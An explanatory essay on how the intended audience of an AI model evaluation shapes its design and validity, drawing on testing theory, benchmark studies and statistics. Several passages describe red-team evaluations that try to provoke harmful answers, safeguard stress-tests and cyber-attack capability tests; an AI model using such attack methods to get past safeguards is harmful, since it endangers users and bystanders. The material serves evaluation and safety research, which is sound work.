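# How the Intended Audience Changes the Design and Validity of AI Model Evaluations

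## What makes an evaluation valid, and who uses the results?

An AI model evaluation is a test or set of tests used to support a claim about an AI model. The claim may be about what the model can do, how often it makes mistakes, or how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it. Companies that build models run evaluations during training and before release. Government bodies, academic researchers, independent testing organisations and businesses that buy AI products also run them. Someone usually uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to release, restrict, buy or trust the model.

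The people making these decisions often use the same words for different things. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers on AI testing, gives the example of "capability evaluations". Developers and regulators use the phrase for tests of whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations thinking of adopting AI use it for tests of whether a system can automate a particular task. A good result on one kind of test does not show that the system would do well on the other.

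### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a team wants to know how well a language model calculates doses of medicine. The team writes 200 tasks, each a question that describes a patient and a drug and asks for one dose in milligrams. The team then chooses the model and records which checkpoint (a version saved at some point in training) it used, because two checkpoints of one model can perform differently. The model attempts the tasks through a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control software around it. Here the harness is a short instruction and a calculator, and the same model might score lower without the calculator. The scoring rule gives one point for a dose within 5% of a pharmacist's answer and zero otherwise. Finally, the team writes a report giving the result as 172 correct answers out of 200, or 86%.

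If other people adopt the same questions and scoring rule to compare models, the test has become a benchmark.

The figure of 86% describes 200 answers under one set of conditions. The scoring rule counts a dose that is 6% too high and a dose that is ten times too high each as one wrong answer, so the figure doesn't show how large the errors were. That matters a great deal to a hospital but hardly matters to a team that wants to know whether last week's training helped.

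### Validity belongs to a use of a score

Educational and psychological testers have argued about what a score can support for about a century, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary. The older view recognised three types of validity: content validity (whether the questions covered the subject), criterion validity (whether scores matched some other measure of success) and construct validity (whether the test captured the underlying trait). The psychologist Samuel Messick thought this division was fragmented and incomplete, partly because it let testers treat the three types as substitutes for one another. His 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* proposed a single concept instead, defining validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. Validity in this sense is a property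 of what the score means rather than of the test itself.

Messick described two main threats to validity, and both apply to the dose test. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out important parts of the ability. A set of 200 questions about healthy adults would omit children and patients with kidney disease, for whom dosing is harder. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the ability affects the score. Convoluted wording could lower the model's score, and familiar questions could raise it, as when a pupil in a reading test already knows the passage. AI researchers call their version of this familiarity problem contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers were in the model's training data or the model could access them during the test.

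Three American professional associations, led by the American Educational Research Association, publish the field's main reference work, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition defines validity as how well theory and evidence back up what people take a score to mean when they use it for a stated purpose. The associations reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". A mathematics test might place a student in a course, count towards a diploma or inform a university's admissions decision, and each use needs its own supporting evidence. Under the *Standards*, the test's developer must support the uses it recommends, and anyone who puts the scores to a new use must supply the evidence for it.

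Under this definition, the same 86% score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another, even though the questions, answers and arithmetic don't change. It may be good evidence that this checkpoint handles such questions better than the previous one, but it is poor support for letting the model set doses without supervision.

The definition does not specify what evidence a tester should collect. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed that the tester first write out the whole chain of reasoning from score to decision, including its assumptions, and then gather evidence on the assumptions most open to doubt. Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place new students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra calculus requires, and that the pass mark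 is in the right place. Less obviously, it also assumes that the remedial course works and that the students who passed would have gained little from taking it. If the remedial course teaches nothing, the placement scheme fails even when the test measures algebra perfectly.

A later guide for medical educators, *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), sets out four steps in Kane's chain. For the dose test they would run as follows:

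- Scoring leads from the model's answers to the figure of 86%. This step fails if the pharmacist's answer key contains mistakes.
- Generalisation leads from these 200 questions to all questions of the same kind. If the 200 are a random sample of such questions, chance alone leaves the model's true rate anywhere between about 81% and 91%.
- Extrapolation leads from written questions to a hospital ward, where notes are incomplete and nobody may have recorded the patient's weight.
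- Implications lead from performance on the ward to a decision, such as letting the model propose doses for a pharmacist to approve. This step depends on how serious the errors are, whether the pharmacist would catch them, and how many errors the ward makes already.

The guide treats the last step, with the decision attached to it, as the most important. The number of steps an evaluation needs therefore depends on who will act on the results. A developer choosing between two checkpoints can often stop after generalisation, but the hospital needs all four steps.

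### The argument for a narrower definition

Some measurement theorists think this account makes "validity" cover far too much. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. On this view, a thermometer is valid for measuring temperature regardless of how anyone uses the reading.

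Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, later restated the objection, arguing that the broad definition confuses three questions. Whether a test measures an attribute is a question of truth, whether anyone has good grounds for believing that it does is a question of evidence, and whether people ought to use the test for some purpose is partly a moral and political question. In their view, the answers share no common scale, so nobody can combine them. Better measurement cannot make up for an unjust use, and benefiting society does not make an IQ test a better measure of intelligence. Borsboom and Wijsen also repeat a practical complaint from the testing scholar Gregory Cizek that no one has ever produced the single integrated judgement the broad definition demands. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek proposes one body of evidence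 for what a score means and another to justify its use.

The education researcher Lorrie Shepard defends the broad definition. Under the narrow one, as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden openly accepted, a test can be valid and still be unreliable, biased or bad at prediction. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, replies that courts, officials and parents have come to understand "valid" as "adequate for its purpose", and that experts who now use the word more narrowly would mislead them. One of Shepard's examples is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 1971 against a company's use of intelligence tests to select employees for higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that scores were related to job performance. Showing that the tests measured intelligence would not have been enough.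 Shepard also points out that an IQ test might work well in research on the effects of foetal alcohol syndrome and still be invalid for placing children in special education, because placement also depends on the claim that the children will learn more there.

Shepard also argues that a test's purpose shapes its content from the start. Classroom teachers need detailed information about how each pupil did on the unit they have just taught, while state officials need broad coverage of a whole year's curriculum. A designer therefore needs to know who will use a reading test's results, and for what purpose, before choosing its content.

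This reply is strong where decisions are at stake, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A hospital that misuses an accurate dose test needs a different remedy from one that uses an inaccurate test, and calling both cases "invalid" could hide which problem occurred. Messick saw this difficulty and separated harm caused by faulty measurement, which testers should investigate, from harm that follows accurate measurement, which is a matter for social policy. The profession has not settled the dispute. Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'*, found scholars moving further apart and listed retiring the word as one of three ways to resolve the disagreement.

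A workable answer for AI evaluations is to keep both questions and name them separately. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability or trait it claims to measure, and validity is whether the result supports a stated use. A failure of the first often causes a failure of the second, but not always. Many early testers cared only whether scores predicted later success, not what the scores measured. The narrow definition would also be hard to apply to much AI testing. Borsboom and Wijsen concede that most educational tests measure a mix of different kinds of knowledge rather than one identifiable thing, and "reasoning" and "safety" in a language model look at least as mixed.

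### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

In 1967 the philosopher Michael Scriven named two purposes of evaluation. Formative evaluation is for improving something while people are still making it, as when a cook tastes the soup. Summative evaluation is for judging whether the finished thing works, as when a restaurant inspector visits. Scriven later sided with the narrow definition of validity and preferred to call usefulness "utility", so a person can think purpose is all-important and still exclude it from that definition.

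In the 2026 essay *Compass and certificate*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo applies the distinction to AI benchmarks, arguing that their critics and defenders are mostly talking about different uses of the same number. A researcher uses a benchmark as a compass, to learn whether a change has made a model better. This requires the ranking of models to be right, but the exact scores can be off. A policymaker who wants to know whether a model is ready for use needs a certificate, so the score itself has to mean something outside the test.

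Koyejo's main evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled pictures, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed almost exactly the same. The dose test shows why such a drop affects some users of the results more than others. Suppose two checkpoints score 86% and 82%, and then 74% and 70% on fresh, harder questions. The developer would still choose the first checkpoint, but a hospital that required at least 85% would now have to reject it.

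The ranking of models does not always hold, however, and Koyejo treats the ImageNet result only as proof that it can. If one company trains its model heavily on questions resembling the test and another does not, the ranking becomes misleading. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. When publication, purchase or approval depends on a score, people have a reason to raise it in ways that do not improve the ability it is meant to measure.

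Koyejo separates who acts on a score from how they read it, so knowing whether someone is a developer isn't enough to tell whether they need a compass or a certificate. For example, a company that sets its own pass mark for release is a developer, but it reads the score as a level and needs the stronger evidence. Problems start when people take a score produced for one use and apply it to another without checking that it is good enough for the new one.

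The two uses also differ in who suffers from mistakes. An evaluation can fail an acceptable model (a false alarm) or pass an unacceptable one (a miss). During development, a team that misreads a score may waste a training run, but it bears that loss itself. Koyejo observes that when a model reaches the market before it is ready, the loss usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement.

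### The four audiences

The audience of an evaluation is the people who act on its result. AI model evaluations have four main audiences, which differ in the decisions they face and in other ways.

| Audience | Decision | Access to the model | What they stand to gain or lose | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | What to fix, which checkpoint to keep, whether to release | Nearly complete: the model's internal parameters, training data and every checkpoint | Revenue, reputation and a lead over competitors | The developer, while the model is in development; users and bystanders, after a miss at release |
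| Regulators | Whether to permit, restrict, investigate or penalise | Whatever the law compels or the developer offers | Public safety, and their own authority and credibility | The public, after a miss; the developer and would-be users, after a false alarm |
| Customers | Whether to buy, for which tasks and with how much supervision | The product or a paid connection to it, along with their own data and staff | Savings and better service, against wasted money and legal liability | The customer, and the patients or clients it serves |
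| The public | Whether to use a model, how far to trust it, what to ask of politicians | Consumer products and published reports | Convenience and help, against personal harm | Individual users, and people who never chose to use the model |

Some organisations belong in more than one row. A firm that builds a tax adviser on top of another company's model is a customer of that company and a developer to its own users. Academic researchers who use scores to improve their methods are much like developers, since they mostly want to know whether a change has helped.

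Outside evaluators are people and organisations that test a model but aren't part of the company that made it. They supply evidence to the audiences rather than being a fifth audience themselves. The same outside test may reach a developer's safety team, a regulator and a newspaper reader, so its validity has to be judged for each of them.

Audiences also differ in what they can do when they distrust a score. A customer can run a small pilot and stop if it goes badly. As Koyejo points out, a regulator cannot experiment in the same way. It often has to act after the fact or demand standardised evidence in advance from companies that have an incentive to target whatever threshold it sets.

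### How practitioners use benchmark scores

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2024) provides some direct evidence that people in different positions read scores differently. In September 2024, the researchers held semi-structured interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. The researchers found them through professional contacts, other interviewees' recommendations and social media posts, and sorted 521 passages from the transcripts into themes.

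All 19 interviewees used benchmarks to compare models with one another. In all three settings, a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it accepted. The groups differed on whether an improved score was enough to act on, and in research it generally was. One interviewee said that a paper whose method did not beat the benchmark would not be published, and another said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher".

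People in product and policy wanted more than a comparison between models. A policy researcher explained that informing a response to AI requires knowing what a model can do in absolute terms, whereas benchmarks mostly show which model is better. A software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark. A scientist who built safety tests for a company became nervous when colleagues called a model "launchable" based on one test. That scientist's team also avoided reporting a single number because of Goodhart's law, which annoyed developers who wanted a number to optimise. Another engineer said it is hard to interpret a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%, because those scores might be far too low to rely on, or very good if human lawyers score 60%.

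The study is good evidence that these differences exist but weak evidence of how common they are. The 19 people recruited in this way are not a representative sample, 16 were men, and few had rejected benchmarks outright. Hardy and colleagues relied on what people said about their work and did not observe them doing it. Policy is especially poorly represented, with only three participants, none of whom gave their role as regulator. No one was interviewed as an ordinary member of the public. Koyejo, whose essay cites the interviews in support of its argument, also co-wrote the study, so the essay and the study are not independent.

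The interviews also suggest that the difference between research and product work is only part of the explanation. Benchmarks worked well in both settings when the score measured something close to what people cared about. Speech recognition was the clearest case, because the task is to transcribe words correctly and the standard measure counts wrongly transcribed words. The fit was worse in medicine, where a doctoral student testing models for clinical use found that multiple-choice scores did not reflect how the models performed in the clinic. Even the software developer who thought speech benchmarks suited the work well would ideally have had speakers of every language spend a couple of hours trying to break the model.

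## How does the decision at stake change the test?

A designer who knows which decision a test will inform can work backwards from it to the tasks, the scoring rule and the harness. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), practitioners at Pattern Labs, describe an order for these steps. They discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, using examples from cybersecurity, but the order suits other decisions too.

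### From the decision to the tasks

Their main example is an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and who fears that it could help people attack critical infrastructure. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Name the decision. The official will allow or refuse deployment after experts have analysed the results. Only the coming year and the official's own jurisdiction matter.
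2. State the claim the decision depends on. Here it is that the system would enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.
3. Describe the conditions of use. The official is worried only about insiders, meaning developers who already work at these sites. Insiders can program and know the infrastructure, so help with those things adds little. What they lack is the skill to move from one computer to others in the network while running malicious code, so this is the capability to test.
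4. Set the threshold. Gekker and colleagues suggest treating the capability as dangerous if the system's code spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts.
5. Choose the tasks and the harness. The test network should run the security products that local infrastructure operators actually use, and the harness should include the tools an insider would have.

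Each step limits what the next one has to cover. An official whose country has no nuclear plants doesn't need a nuclear scenario, and a test about insiders can leave out the skill of researching a target from outside. If the official feared foreign hackers instead, that skill would matter and the test would need different tasks.

A hospital following the same steps would design a very different test. Suppose it is deciding whether the model from the dose test should propose doses for a pharmacist to approve. It needs to establish that pharmacists who use the model will make no more serious errors than they make now. The conditions of use include incomplete notes and a busy ward, and the threshold comes from the ward's current error rate. For the tasks, pharmacists should work through real patient records using the product the hospital would buy.

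The decision at stake also affects what a test's design prioritises. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a template from Meta for documenting evaluations, observes that tests for guiding development favour speed and detailed diagnosis, while tests for choosing between models favour standardisation. Tests of readiness for deployment favour caution, with particular attention to rare but serious errors.

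Designers who skip the early steps can end up with good tasks that measure the wrong thing. Several teams have tested models' hacking ability with challenges from CSAW, a cybersecurity competition, but Gekker and colleagues point out that some of these challenges have little to do with security, including one about finding a path through a maze. Scoring can go wrong too, because a pass-or-fail rule gives zero to a model that completes 90% of a task and fails at the last step. That rule suits a decision about models that attack on their own, but a human attacker could complete that last step, so a decision about human misuse needs a score for each part of the task. Gekker and colleagues also want everyone to agree on the threshold before testing begins, because disputes about it do far more damage after the results are known.

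This advice is sensible, but it rests on the authors' experience. They ran no experiment to check whether tests designed in this order lead to better decisions.

### How sure the decision maker needs to be

The 10% figure in the infrastructure example defines a dangerous model, but not how sure the official must be that a model is dangerous before restricting it. That depends on how much harm would come from restricting a safe model and from failing to restrict a dangerous one.

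Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given all the evidence. Let F be the cost of a false alarm (restricting an acceptable model) and M the cost of a miss (allowing a dangerous one). If the official restricts the model, the probability that this is a mistake is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If the official allows it, the expected cost is pM. Restricting the model is the cheaper choice when

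pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The official should then restrict even a model that is 98% likely to be safe. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. A developer and a regulator who weigh the two mistakes differently can therefore agree about the evidence, reason correctly, and still make opposite decisions.

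Medical researchers use the same rule, often in reverse. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A man who waited for a 50% risk would be treating the two as equally bad, and Vickers and colleagues doubt that many men would do this. They suggest that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, and check whether a test is worth using across that range instead of using one threshold for everybody.

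Working in reverse could also help an official who cannot put a price on a cyberattack that has never happened. The official can ask what probability of danger would justify a restriction, and then consider whether the ratio this implies between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm seems reasonable. The choice is still partly political, because false alarms and misses usually harm different people and somebody has to decide how to weigh those harms. The rule also assumes there are only two options. A regulator who can approve a small, reversible trial has a third, which may do less harm than either.

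How large a test must be depends partly on how much worse one wrong decision would be than the other. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers deploying an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur also assumes that an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as an unsafe one. If an unsafe model would give a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, the regulator needs 915 prompts with no harmful answers before allowing deployment. The number rises to 9,204 if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and to 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

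The rarity of the harm affects these numbers much more than the cost ratio does. At the 1-in-100 rate, raising the ratio from 2 to 100 increases the number of prompts the regulator needs from 138 to 915, which is less than a sevenfold increase, while making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the number by ten. By the same formula, a regulator who initially saw only a 10% chance that the model was unsafe would need about 480 prompts instead of 915. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, would be large enough for this regulator but too small for the other one.

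All these figures assume that the prompts are independent and resemble those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to those messages. But most of the messages came from ordinary users, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

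### When one success is enough, and when every step must work

The conditions of use also determine whether a given success rate is high or low. A model that completes a task 4% of the time is useless to a customer who wants the task done, but an attacker may need only one success. If the attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.96^100, or about 98.3%.

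The opposite problem arises when a job has many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get ten steps in a row right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), so its per-step score makes it look more dependable than it is for a customer who needs all ten to be correct.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends looking at both, since a large gap between them suggests that the model's success depends heavily on chance.

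Both calculations above assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect the next. But models tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. The table shows how much this matters when the average success rate stays the same.

| Where the failures fall | Attacker: 4% average, needs one success in 100 tries at a task | Customer: 90% average, needs ten correct steps in one job |
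|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all tasks | 98.3% | 35% |
| Unevenly between two halves of the tasks | 50% (success rates of 8% and 0%) | 55% (success rates of 100% and 80%) |
| Entirely on the same tasks | 4% | 90% |

When failures cluster, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a hopeless task, and a customer's job that starts well keeps going well. Clustering therefore lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once and raises the customer's chance of getting every step right. The attacker can get around this by trying 100 unrelated targets once each, which brings the chance back to 98.3%. Similarly, if the customer's ten steps are ten unrelated kinds of work, the customer's chance falls back to 35%.

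In practice, failures cluster strongly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a benchmark of 507 business tasks that each model attempted 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of single attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 58.31% chance of success, the model would have succeeded all 20 times on about one task in 48,000. It actually did so on 46.89% of the tasks. The best model also depended on the measure used. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.60% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts and second on solving tasks every time.

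To estimate an attacker's chances, an evaluator therefore needs to measure the success rate on each task by running it many times. Even then, repeated failure is weak evidence that the model can't do the task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the standard estimate of pass@k is zero when every attempt has failed, although the true rate may be higher. For example, a model with a 4% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail 20 times in a row 44% of the time.

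Extra attempts help most when somebody can tell which one worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit several answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. The extra submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they were not. Attackers often get this feedback automatically, since a break-in either works or fails. A hospital that receives five different dose recommendations for one patient does not. For the same reason, a test that gives credit if any submission is correct fits the attacker's situation better than the hospital's. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

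Price matters too. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular, recommends calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. In AISI's tests, an attempt at a cyber task cost about $10 on average. At that price, a 4% success rate means $250 per success, which many criminals could afford.

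### Reading a score as a rank or as a level

Koyejo's compass depends on the order of the scores holding, while the certificate depends on their level holding. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and assembled a new test of 10,000 images. When they ran models from about a decade of research on both tests, scores were 11 to 14 points lower on the new one, but the order of the models barely changed.

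The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, a famous early system, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. AlexNet ranked 64th on both tests. The best model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but those two had been only 0.4 points apart on the first test.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than the older ones did. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the newest should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found a bias in how the replication had matched the difficulty of the two sets. Recht's team had used the share of workers who agreed that an image fitted its label, and those shares were noisy. Correcting for this explained all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.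 The level of the score therefore depended heavily on a small detail of how people had selected the images.

Models' rankings are less stable when the new test differs in more than difficulty. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared language models' rankings on tests of common sense with their rankings on practical tasks that people might use such tests to choose models for. Models typically moved six or seven places, and the top three on one list were rarely the top three on the other. Changing the mix of subjects can also change the rankings. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) built many 1,000-question tests from one large collection, using four methods of selecting questions. The choice of method changed a model's accuracy by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 points in Korean, which sometimes reversed the order of two models and changed which one a buyer would pick.

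The evidence is mixed on whether contamination changes how models rank. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models' scores on original questions and on paraphrases of them. Leaked questions raised scores, but mostly by similar amounts, so the ranking rarely changed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked at recent models across 20 benchmarks and found that some could reproduce complete test questions and answers. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

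Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. Giving no credit for leaked questions can exaggerate the changes in rank, because the model might have solved some of them anyway. Comparing originals with paraphrases avoids that problem, but memorising a question may also help a model answer a paraphrase of it. The 47-model study used results released in 2024, and leaks may have become more uneven since then. Uneven leaks matter less to a developer comparing its own checkpoints, which usually share most of their training data, than to a customer comparing models from different companies.

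### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like them

A score can also describe two different quantities, and the decision determines which one matters. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) define both in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all possible questions similar to those in the set.

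Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 80%. If the decision concerns only these 200 questions, the only uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers again. A model that always repeats its answers has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%. If the decision concerns a wider class of questions that these 200 represent, a different 200 could have produced a different score. The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200, or about 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 points either way, so the model's generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%.

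A hospital needs generalized accuracy, because its future patients aren't among the 200 questions. If the hospital requires at least 75%, a score of 80% on this test is not quite enough to show that the model meets the requirement. A developer checking whether an update broke anything that worked before may only need benchmark accuracy.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says that evaluators often fail to make clear which quantity they are estimating. The simple formula above gives a valid margin for generalized accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy while their generalized accuracies were too close to separate. Asking each question several times reduces the uncertainty that comes from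 inconsistent answers, but it can't make up for having too few questions. Keller and colleagues also show that a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty can narrow the margin further, but it requires more assumptions.

The formula treats the questions as independent draws from the wider class, but benchmark questions often come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors for two popular tests to account for this and found that they could be more than three times as large as the simple formula gives. Suppose the 200 dose questions consisted of ten questions about each of 20 patient descriptions, and answers about the same patient were slightly correlated, at 0.1. Under the standard correction, the test would carry about as much information as 105 independent questions, and the margin would grow from 5.5 to 7.6 points.

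*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench, a test of software repair that draws all its tasks from 12 Python repositories. A developer who wants to know how a model does on those 12 can treat the benchmark as large. A company that wants to know how the model will do on its own codebase has only 12 independent sources to judge from, however many tasks each supplies.

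### The harness and the budget

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises outside evaluators which of three kinds of harness to use for each of three kinds of claim. The table below condenses the playbook's table.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do a certain kind of task when the evaluator tries to draw out its strongest performance | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | The harness, tools, budget and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
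| One system outperforms another under the same conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | The shared setup, the cost, and its known limitations |
| A system's safeguards hold up against a certain kind of attack | A setup designed to produce the strongest credible attack by that kind of attacker | The safeguards tested, the method of attack, the harness and the budget |

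OpenAI wrote for people who test dangerous capabilities and safeguards, so the table leaves out the claim customers usually need, that a product will do their work at an acceptable price. The right harness for testing that claim is the one the customer will use, even if a stronger one exists.

The size of the budget can change the result as much as the tools do. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the pieces of text (often parts of words) that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a test of seven models on two simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. The operator could get this improvement by spending more money, without any technical skill.

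A score at 10 million tokens is useful for comparing models. On the corporate network, the average number of steps completed at that budget rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. But the score is a poor guide for a regulator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do. The best single run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom also work at AISI, note that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview has since completed both attacks. OpenAI advises evaluators to present the score as a lower bound when performance is still rising at the largest budget tested.

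Larger token budgets help much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues gave models far more tokens than usual on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from the usual level to the largest tested added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the gains varied widely between models. It added only 0.3 points on a software engineering benchmark, where the usual budget was already large, and 0.3 on a set of medical conversations. These results are for a simple harness, and a different one might have produced gains where theirs did not. They also found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a comparison at a small fixed budget can understate how much better a new model is.

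Evaluators sometimes deliberately accept an understated score. In another set of cyber tests, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and used a simple harness. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer estimate how long a task they could manage. The limit kept the models comparable, and AISI says the results understate what they could do with more tokens and a better harness. This is reasonable for tracking progress, but the same results could mislead an official who has set a danger threshold. AISI and Irregular illustrate the risk with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An official using the 10% threshold from the infrastructure example would clear this model only if it were tested with the lower token limit.

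OpenAI also has a commercial interest in some of its advice. It asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding product, and it suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding systems from different companies. The request for a Codex baseline on OpenAI's models is fair, since many people will use the models that way, and a stronger harness can make a model look more dangerous as well as more capable. Using Codex to compare competitors' models is harder to justify, because OpenAI develops Codex alongside its own models, and a competitor's model may do worse in it than in its own developer's harness. Evaluators could reduce this risk by choosing a fixed set of harnesses from several companies in advance, which OpenAI's table also allows.

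## What can a developer's own tests show?

A developer tests a model many times before anyone outside the company can use it. The team uses the results to choose between the checkpoints that training produces, look for regressions (things an earlier version did well and a newer one does badly), and try to work out why failures happen. Near the end, the company also uses them to decide whether to release the model. Several developers also check their models against a safety framework, a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the precautions that apply above each one.

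### Five jobs for internal evaluations

These jobs need different tests, even when they all concern the same ability. The examples in the table use the dose test where possible.

| Job | Example question | What matters most | What the test can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing checkpoints | Does today's checkpoint calculate doses better than yesterday's? | Speed, and sensitivity to small differences | A score that means something outside the test |
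| Catching regressions | Did training for a friendlier tone damage the arithmetic? | Wide coverage, with the same questions and harness every time | Difficult questions |
| Diagnosing failures | Why are the doses for children too high? | Detail, including full transcripts and errors sorted by type | A representative sample |
| Deciding on release | Is the model good enough to offer to pharmacists? | A meaningful absolute level, on fresh questions in realistic conditions | Speed |
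| Checking a safety threshold | Could the model give an unskilled attacker dangerous help? | Strong elicitation, and a level tied to the harm | Resemblance to ordinary use |

A developer comparing checkpoints can detect small differences with a fairly small test because both checkpoints answer the same questions. Suppose they score 86% and 82% on the 200 dose questions. If each had answered a different set of 200, the standard error of the four-point gap would be about 3.7 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. When they answer the same questions, the gap depends only on the questions where one checkpoint is right and the other is wrong. If only the first is right on ten questions and only the second is right on two, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points, and the gap is probably real.

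Regression tests need separate results for each subject, because an average can hide a loss in one of them. Developers publish some of these results in a system card, the report on a model's tests that accompanies its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in long conversations, the model did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

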